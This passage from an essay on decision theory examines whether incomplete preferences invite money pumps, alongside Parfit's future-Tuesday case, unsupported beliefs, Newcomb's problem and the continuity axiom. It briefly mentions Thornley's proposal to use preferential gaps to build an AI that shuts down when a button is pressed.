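*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) presents theorems about how agents with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies. The post replies to *Why Not Subagents?*, in which Wentworth says he now thinks that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. He had earlier described an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom pizza or mushroom for anchovy, and had seen nothing inherently wrong with it. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI system that willingly shuts down when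 someone presses a button.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that its proposal removes the gaps at the start. If Clara settles on "swap once and keep the album", she will behave from then on like someone who prefers the album. She needn't actually prefer it, since she might settle on the egg if she faced the same offers next week. But if an agent chooses a plan for its whole future at the start, it never makes a fresh choice later, and the gap may no longer affect what it does.

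Others object that Clara, following the policy, behaves just as someone indifferent between the egg and the album would. She does at Chang's two nodes, where an indifferent person would also end up with the egg or the album and never with the egg less a dollar. But on other days, Clara might choose the album over the egg, and the egg less a dollar over the album, while always choosing the egg over the egg less a dollar. If her attitudes haven't changed, no utility function on these three things fits all of those choices. One would fit if each outcome included what she had turned down to get it, but it would then be a utility function on histories, and everyone maximizes some utility function on histories.

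### Can preferences force Clara to pay?

Gustafsson thinks that gaps are irrational. He starts from the claim that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Clara does this if she swaps twice, so at least one of the swaps must have been a mistake. He argues that it can't have been the second, because at node 2 she can no longer keep the egg for free, and the fact that she once could is a sunk cost. The general principle, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision that the chooser can still reach.

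So the mistake must have been the first swap. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what a person will actually do later. Clara was therefore wrong to swap the egg for the album even if she then keeps the album. This is surprising, because the swap looks harmless if she is certain that she will keep it. Gustafsson suggests that this worry is really a doubt about separability.

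With this rule of caution, he can construct a pump that forces Clara to pay. She starts with the egg again, and an exploiter makes her up to four offers, stopping if she accepts one.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. Suppose that a dollar or two never settles her choice between the egg and the album. At the last offer, she might keep the egg or take the album less $1. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so the rule of caution requires her to accept. This makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg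 less $2, which is worse than the egg less $1, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. The rule then requires her to accept the first offer and pay a dollar for her own egg.

If she follows Thornley's policy, the reasoning fails at both points where it relied on her caution. Once she has refused the album, she won't take the album less a dollar, so she can safely refuse the third offer. She also won't pay $2 once she has refused to pay $1. She can therefore refuse every offer and keep the egg.

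This policy violates separability, because what Clara does at one node depends on what she turned down at another. This raises the same question about rationality as the case of Iris, who could avoid her fee by sticking to a plan. Clara might say that "the egg less a dollar when I could have kept the egg" is a different outcome from "the egg less a dollar". Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about the difference. His case for completeness, like Broome's treatment of outcomes, therefore depends partly on a judgment about which distinctions a rational person may draw.

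To support predictions about AI, the argument needs a different premise: that an advanced system's choices won't depend on what it has turned down. Thornley finds this easy to doubt because a system can gain by letting past offers affect its choices. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions separability on similar grounds. A system that can store a record of past offers has no obvious need to ignore it.

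Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a person into irrationality in some possible situation. This makes sense as a principle about rationality, because it would be odd if Clara's rationality depended on whom she happened to meet. But people lose money only in trades they actually make. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles among three options even when each director's preferences are consistent, and boards have survived competition. To predict that a system will lose the gaps in its preferences, we would need evidence that it will be offered trades that exploit them and that a policy like Thornley's won't protect it.

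Even if we accept all of Gustafsson's principles, it doesn't follow that everyone who violates the axioms can be exploited. His money pumps for transitivity and independence assume complete preferences, and for continuity he offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Someone who violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however tiny. She gets something she wants for her penny, even if we think she is foolish.

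### What counts as a coherence theorem

The title of Thornley's post annoyed some readers. He defines coherence theorems as theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. One commenter calls this a bad definition and would apply the name to any proof that an agent who follows certain principles has a certain property, which would include von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The commenter adds that one could use Thornley's method to claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that nobody has proved the assumptions of Arrow's theorem (a result about the limits of voting systems).

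Thornley answers that people may use the name "coherence theorem" however they like. If it covers von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, then coherence theorems exist, but the premise that every violator is liable to pursue a dominated strategy is still not one of them. He is right, and the comparison with voting supports him. We can't infer from Arrow's theorem alone that a particular country's elections must go wrong, because we would first have to show that they meet its conditions.

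The commenter also doubts that most of the writers Thornley criticizes believed anything so strong. A very powerful system might satisfy the axioms except in one trivial matter that never comes up, which would hardly weaken the case for worrying about it. The commenter finds completeness quite reasonable and asks for a realistic example of a highly capable, economically useful system that violates it. These are fair questions, but they are about how likely AI systems are to have large gaps in their preferences, and no representation theorem bears on that.

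Thornley's claim was about the theorems people had cited by 2023. Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 toy theorem is closer to what he said was missing, but it applies only when there is no uncertainty and only the final state has value.

### Many utility functions instead of one

If Clara's preferences satisfy the other axioms, we can still represent them with numbers. The economist Robert Aumann, who explored this in 1962, called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms because he found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Gustafsson repeats Aumann's example of someone who compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. She prefers the cocoa if coffee is likely and the lottery if coffee is unlikely. In between, there may be a range of probabilities at which she has no preference, rather than an exact probability at which she is indifferent.

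The method that gave us Ana's utilities would fail here, because it needs a lottery that is exactly as good as the cocoa. If tea has a utility of 1 and coffee 0, it might show only that cocoa is worse than a lottery with more than a 0.7 chance of tea and better than one with less than a 0.4 chance. Aumann's solution was a utility function that always gives a preferred lottery higher expected utility, but may also give one lottery higher expected utility than another when the person has no preference between them. Cocoa could have a utility of 0.5 or 0.6, for example. We can't recover her preferences from either number, because each also ranks options that she doesn't.

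Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, represent incomplete preferences exactly with a set of utility functions. A person finds one lottery at least as good as another if and only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set.

Suppose that two utility functions represent Clara's preferences, and both add 1 for each dollar. The first assigns 1,000 to the egg and 400 to the album, and the second assigns 400 to the egg and 1,000 to the album. The functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, so she has a gap between them. Adding a dollar to the egg raises it to 1,001 on the first function and 401 on the second, so the gap remains, even though both functions rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone. If we add $600 instead, the egg reaches 1,600 on the first function and ties with the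 album on the second, so she prefers the egg with $600 to the album.

Some lotteries are easier for her to evaluate than their prizes. A coin toss between the egg and the album has an expected utility of 700 on both functions, so she is indifferent between the toss and $700. But she has a gap between $700 and each of the two prizes.

Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists if preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the space of outcomes is compact, a mathematical condition that any finite list of outcomes meets. They also prove that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, although sets that differ in minor ways can represent the same preferences. For example, adding the average of Clara's two functions as a third doesn't change the preferences represented, because whenever the first two agree on a ranking, the average gives the same ranking.

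The theorem implies only that Clara's preferences match the comparisons on which all the functions agree. It doesn't imply that two parts of her mind disagree, one that loves jewels and one that loves memories. It also doesn't imply anything about what she will do when the functions disagree, which is the question that Thornley's policy and Petersen's theorems concern.

*On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti 2008) gives each option an interval of utility instead of a number. In an interval order, a person prefers one option to another only if its whole interval lies higher. This could represent Clara if she still had no preference when we added a dollar to the egg, but preferred the album when we added the dollar to it instead. The egg would have a narrow interval, with or without the dollar, and the album a wide one. But if she has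 no preference in either case, no intervals will work. The egg with a dollar would have to lie wholly above the egg, and the album with a dollar wholly above the album. At least one of the prizes with a dollar would then lie wholly above the other prize without one, so Clara would have a preference between them.

### Two closed boxes

Incomplete preferences raise a difficulty that doesn't involve exploitation. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then tapes a dollar to the left box. Both of Clara's utility functions give the left box an expected utility of 701 and the right box 700, so she should prefer the left. But she has no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album, or between the album with a dollar and the egg. So she knows that if she looked inside, she would stop preferring the left box, whatever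 she found.

One can defend Clara's preference for the left box by stochastic dominance, because each box gives her the same chances of an egg and an album, and the left box adds a dollar to whichever it holds. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) examines how that principle applies to people with incomplete preferences. But if Clara knows that she does not prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right, it is hard to see why she must take the left box.

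Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that we should revise decision theory to cover people like Clara. The orthodox theory gives them no advice and treats them as irrational, although incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, is less sure that such preferences are rational. He presents a new puzzle about someone who loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons, develops a theory of choice in response, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences. Such an argument for completeness would not depend on anyone losing money.

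## A patient indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays: what consistent preferences leave open

The dispute about Clara is over whether rationality requires satisfying the axioms. Even if it does, someone might satisfy all of them and still be irrational. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except for any pleasure or pain on a future Tuesday.

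Suppose this patient, Hugo, needs an operation next week. For him, mild pain on Monday has a utility of −1, agony on Wednesday −100, and agony on Tuesday 0, the same as no pain at all. He therefore chooses agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

If Hugo ranks lotteries by their expected utility, he satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms:

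- His ranking is complete and transitive, because it follows the order of the numbers.
- It is continuous. For example, mild pain on Monday ranks between Tuesday's agony and Wednesday's. A 0.5% chance of Wednesday's agony, with Tuesday's otherwise, has an expected utility of −0.5, which is better than the mild pain. A 2% chance has −2, which is worse.
- It satisfies independence. For example, if we mix both Monday's mild pain and Tuesday's agony with an equal chance of Wednesday's agony, we get −50.5 and −50, so Tuesday's agony still comes out ahead.

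We would have reached the same result with any other utilities for the outcomes, because the theorem doesn't restrict which utility function a person has. Anyone who thinks that being rational means only obeying the axioms must accept that Hugo is rational. That view depends on the premise that no other requirements apply to his preferences, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### Can a desire be irrational?

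Parfit thinks Hugo is irrational because Hugo prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Someone might choose the worse pain to do penance or to make himself tougher, but the fact that it will fall on a Tuesday is not a reason to choose it. Parfit is criticizing how Hugo chooses between experiences, given how much each will hurt. His criticism doesn't extend to tastes. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is making a mistake.

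David Hume held that reasoning concerns only beliefs, so a desire can be unreasonable only if it involves a fault in the person's beliefs. Hugo's beliefs have no such fault. Parfit answers that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (Cogito, 1995), he adds that if we can't have reasons to care about things, we should conclude that we can't have reasons to believe things either. A follower of Hume can resist this comparison, because evidence gives us reasons for a belief by bearing on whether it is true, and desires are not true or false.

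Parfit compares Hugo with people who care less about pain the further off it is, and with an imaginary man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. That man prefers three weeks of pain in 13 months to two weeks of pain in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half weeks. His preferences can satisfy the axioms too. Parfit thinks they are irrational because the one-year cutoff is arbitrary, though he allows that caring less about more distant pain might be defensible.

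The philosopher Richard Chappell develops the complaint about arbitrariness in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007). He says Hugo fails to treat like cases alike, and would have more coherent desires if he cared about Tuesdays as he does about other days. The axioms don't require coherence this strong. A commenter objects that the same reasoning would lead Hugo to care about everyone's happiness, then about every organism's, and eventually to rank all outcomes equally, since that is the simplest pattern. Chappell replies that the difference between happiness and misery matters, unlike the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday. So we need to know which differences matter before we can tell which cases are alike, just as we needed to know this to apply Broome's requirements of indifference.

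### Street's defense of the patient

Sharon Street defends such people in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She is a Humean about reasons. The philosopher Kenneth Walden quotes her view that what a person has reason to do depends on "his or her particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". On this view, if Hugo's indifference fits with everything else he values, he has no reason to avoid pain on a future Tuesday.

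Street distinguishes two versions of the case, according to Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In the first, Hugo's concern changes at midnight. Like Parfit's original patient, he cares about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday arrives. On Monday, he would swap a mildly painful operation on Wednesday for an agonizing one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, he would pay to swap back. If he makes both trades, he ends up with the operation he started with and less money. If he foresees this on Monday, he will try to make the first swap irreversible. Street describes his earlier and later stages as at war with each other. Yet his preferences can satisfy the axioms on Monday and again on Tuesday, because the axioms don't require the two rankings to agree.

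In the second version, a man called Indy doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. He becomes detached from it, like a Buddhist monk enduring hot coals, so he doesn't really suffer. Scheduling his operation for a Tuesday no longer seems so irrational.

Chappell objects that Indy's preferences may track suffering and not the day. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. To separate the two explanations, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when the machine will make him believe it is Wednesday so that he doesn't become detached. If he picks Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, his detachment can no longer explain why his choice seemed reasonable.

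This is a good objection to using Indy to make Hugo look sane, but it doesn't refute Street's general view, which seems to permit either choice as long as it fits Indy's other values. Chappell says that real indifference to future Tuesdays still seems as irrational as ever, but a determined Humean may not share that intuition. The axioms can't settle the matter, because one choice maximizes Indy's expected utility if his utilities depend on suffering, and the other does if they depend on the day.

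### Consistent beliefs without evidence

The axioms are just as permissive about beliefs. Suppose Felix has one of a million tickets in a raffle with a prize of $1 million. He is 99% sure that he will win, though he knows how many tickets there are and has no reason for his confidence. He divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other tickets, treats coin tosses as everyone else does, and ranks acts by expected utility. If each dollar has the same utility for him, he would pay up to $990,000 for his ticket.

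Felix can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Savage's theorem derives a probability of 0.99 from his preferences, whether or not his evidence supports that number. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from his beliefs, because Felix loses no money if his ticket wins. The axioms even allow him to be certain of winning.

To criticize Felix, we need a further principle, such as that if someone knows the chance of an event, and nothing else relevant, their confidence in the event should equal that chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can interpret the probabilities in expected utility theory as a person's degrees of belief, as objective chances, or as the degrees of belief that her evidence warrants. On either of the last two interpretations, Felix shouldn't pay $990,000 for his ticket. But this advice depends on an account of chance or evidence that the axioms don't contain.

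Many decision theorists accept this limit. Bradley says that his principles require only consistency and are not meant to dictate what anyone should believe or value. On this view, Felix and Hugo may be open to criticism, but decision theory provides no grounds for it.

### Learning that the ticket lost

It may seem that Felix's mistake will correct itself as he learns more. Suppose that three newspapers independently report whether his ticket won, and each is right 90% of the time. All three say it lost. Conditionalization tells him to divide his earlier probability that he would win and the first paper would say he had lost by his earlier probability that it would say he had lost:

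(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.099 / 0.108 ≈ 0.92.

The second report lowers his confidence to 0.55 and the third to about 0.12. If he had started out completely certain, he would remain certain under conditionalization no matter how many papers he read.

Savage's axioms don't require Felix to conditionalize, because they apply to his preferences at one time. They do constrain the plans he makes before opening a newspaper. For the case where the first paper says he lost, he must rank his options as someone with a probability of 0.92 would. But if he reads that report and becomes even more confident that he won, his new preferences can still satisfy the axioms. To show that he has gone wrong, we need an argument that he should follow his earlier plan, such as the Dutch book argument for conditionalization.

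### One box or two

The theorems also don't settle how a person should use her beliefs when her choice is evidence about something it can't affect. In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put either $1 million or nothing in a closed box. You can take only the closed box, or both it and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor put in the million if she predicted that you would take only the closed box, and otherwise left it empty. You think there is a 90% chance that she is right, whichever choice you make.

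Suppose that each dollar adds one unit of utility. In Jeffrey's theory, we weight each outcome by its probability given the act:

- Closed box only: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- Both boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

In Newcomb's problem, Jeffrey's rule implies that you should take only the closed box. Savage's theory weights outcomes by the probabilities of states, which are the same for every act. If x is the probability that the million is in the closed box, taking only that box has an expected utility of 1,000,000x and taking both has 1,000,000x + 1,000, so on Savage's theory you should take both, whatever x is. Jeffrey's rule is the basis of evidential decision theory, and causal decision theorists use variants of Savage's rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two rules agree if the acts are probabilistically independent of the states,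 at least when each act and state together determine the outcome.

Someone who takes only the closed box need not violate Savage's axioms. Suppose the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Taking only the closed box yields $1 million if she is right and nothing if she is wrong, while taking both yields $1,000 if she is right and $1,001,000 if she is wrong. If the probability that she is right is 0.9, Savage's formula gives 900,000 for taking only the closed box and 101,000 for taking both, as Jeffrey's did. A causal decision theorist will object that these are not proper states, since your choice helps to determine whether she is right. That objection relies on a premise about what may count as a state, which the axioms don't supply because they take the states as given.

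Jeffrey's theory also has a disputed premise, since it assigns probabilities to acts. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that a person shouldn't assign probabilities to acts while she is freely deciding among them. Joyce's framework covers both theories by having a person evaluate an act by supposing that she performs it. An evidential decision theorist supposes that the act is in fact performed, and revises her other beliefs as she would on learning this. A causal decision theorist asks what would happen if she were to perform it. Joyce's representation theorem applies to both kinds of supposition, so we need some other argument to choose between them.

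### Axioms that make the proof work

Also, not every axiom is a requirement of rationality. Suppes distinguished rationality axioms from structural axioms, which ensure that there are enough acts, events or outcomes for the proof. Savage's P6, which requires arbitrarily improbable events, is structural, so someone who violates it need not be irrational.

But we can't set P6 aside as a harmless technicality. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed what can go wrong without it. Suppose that Gita is betting on a race with five horses. Each ticket pays $10 if any of the horses on it wins, and four of her preferences are these:

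| Gita prefers a ticket on | to a ticket on |
|---|---|
| horse 1 | horses 2 and 4 |
| horses 3 and 4 | horses 1 and 2 |
| horses 2 and 5 | horses 1 and 4 |
| horses 1, 2 and 4 | horses 3 and 5 |

No probabilities fit these preferences. If some did, the probabilities of the four tickets on the left would add up to more than those of the four on the right. But each horse appears equally often in both columns, so the sums must be equal. Yet Gita can have a ranking of all possible tickets on the race that includes these four preferences and satisfies all of Savage's axioms except P6.

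Something does seem wrong with her preferences. If she holds the four tickets on the right and pays a cent to swap each for the one on the left, she ends up four cents poorer, with the same winnings as before whichever horse comes first. (This assumes that holding the other tickets doesn't affect what she will pay.) P6 excludes her because, in a world with enough small events, the other axioms rule out her four preferences. So a structural axiom may exclude some preferences that we expected the rationality axioms to exclude.

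### Green socks and immortality

Continuity is harder to classify. *VNM expected utility theory* tests it on someone who prefers green socks to red ones but would not give up any chance of immortality to get them. Suppose Ingrid has this attitude and prefers immortality to either pair of socks. If immortality has a utility of 1 and red socks have 0, green socks must have some positive utility u. She would then prefer green socks for certain to any lottery that gives her immortality with a probability below u and red socks otherwise. But Ingrid would take the lottery however small the chance of immortality, so no positive u fits her preferences, and she violates continuity.

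It's hard to say what she has done wrong. She knows what she wants, and she never trades away anything she cares about more for something she cares about less. We also couldn't prove from any finite list of her choices that she violates the axiom. If the smallest chance of immortality we have seen her choose over green socks is one in a billion, then giving the socks a trillionth of the utility of immortality fits all her choices.

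Ingrid's attitude is easy to confuse with a very strong preference. *VNM expected utility theory* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says there is no finite N for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever with a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. The post suggests that he may give immortality absolute priority over any finite life, but this preference alone is compatible with continuity. It fits a utility of 1 for living forever and a utility between 0 and 0.9 for every finite life, since the first gamble is then worth at most about 0.72 (0.800001 × 0.9) and the second is worth at least 0.8.

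In 1952, Melvin Hausner proved a representation theorem that does without continuity. It replaces the single utility with an ordered list, and a person ranks lotteries by their expected values on the first item. If these are equal, she compares the second, and so on, as we alphabetize words. Ingrid's utilities could be

- immortality: (1, 0)
- green socks: (0, 1)
- red socks: (0, 0).

A one-in-a-million chance of immortality, with red socks otherwise, has expected values of (0.000001, 0). She prefers this to green socks for certain, which has values of (0, 1), because its first number is higher. If two lotteries each give her a 30% chance of immortality, with green socks otherwise in one and red in the other, their values are (0.3, 0.7) and (0.3, 0), so she prefers the first.

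The first function on the list is unique up to positive affine transformation, like a vNM utility function. The second is less constrained. We could give immortality (1, 50) instead of (1, 0) without changing any of Ingrid's preferences, because the second numbers matter only when the chances of immortality are equal. So the list doesn't determine how many pairs of green socks immortality is worth.

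*VNM expected utility theory* argues that giving up continuity makes little practical difference. Almost anything Ingrid does could slightly affect her chances of immortality, so she should usually keep thinking about those chances instead of socks. Her second utility matters only when she can't tell which option gives her a better chance, for example if she has to bid in one of two auctions for socks before time runs out. This is a good reason to use ordinary expected utility as an approximation, but it doesn't show that Ingrid's preferences are irrational.

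### Preferences that could be completed

One reply to these difficulties is that a rational person needn't satisfy every axiom, as long as she could satisfy them all by adding to the preferences she has. Bradley uses this idea of coherently extendable preferences in his theory of people who lack opinions on some matters. He finds it obvious that we are not required to have opinions about everything.

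This reply handles some cases well. Someone who has considered only whether an egg is good or rotten can add preferences about coin tosses. Clara could fill the gap between the egg and the album without changing her mind about anything else. She doesn't have to do so now, and the gap no longer counts as a fault. Gita can't extend her preferences. If she could, Savage's theorem would give her probabilities that fit them, and no probabilities do. The test therefore rules out her preferences, which the rationality axioms alone allow.

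But the test depends on which axioms the extended preferences have to satisfy. Ingrid already refuses every trade that would risk her immortality for socks, so adding preferences can't make her satisfy continuity. If we require only Hausner's axioms, she passes. People who make the Allais choices fail if the axioms include independence and may pass otherwise. We still need separate arguments about which axioms rationality requires.

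It is also unclear how the mother with one gift could pass the test, since Savage's axioms would require her to rank impossible acts.

Extendable preferences also don't determine a single probability function. If someone would rather bet that the egg is good than that it is rotten, and has no other preferences about bets, any probability above 1/2 that the egg is good fits her preferences. One extension assigns 0.51 and another assigns 0.99. Both satisfy Savage's axioms, so she can't use the test to choose between them and would need evidence about the egg.
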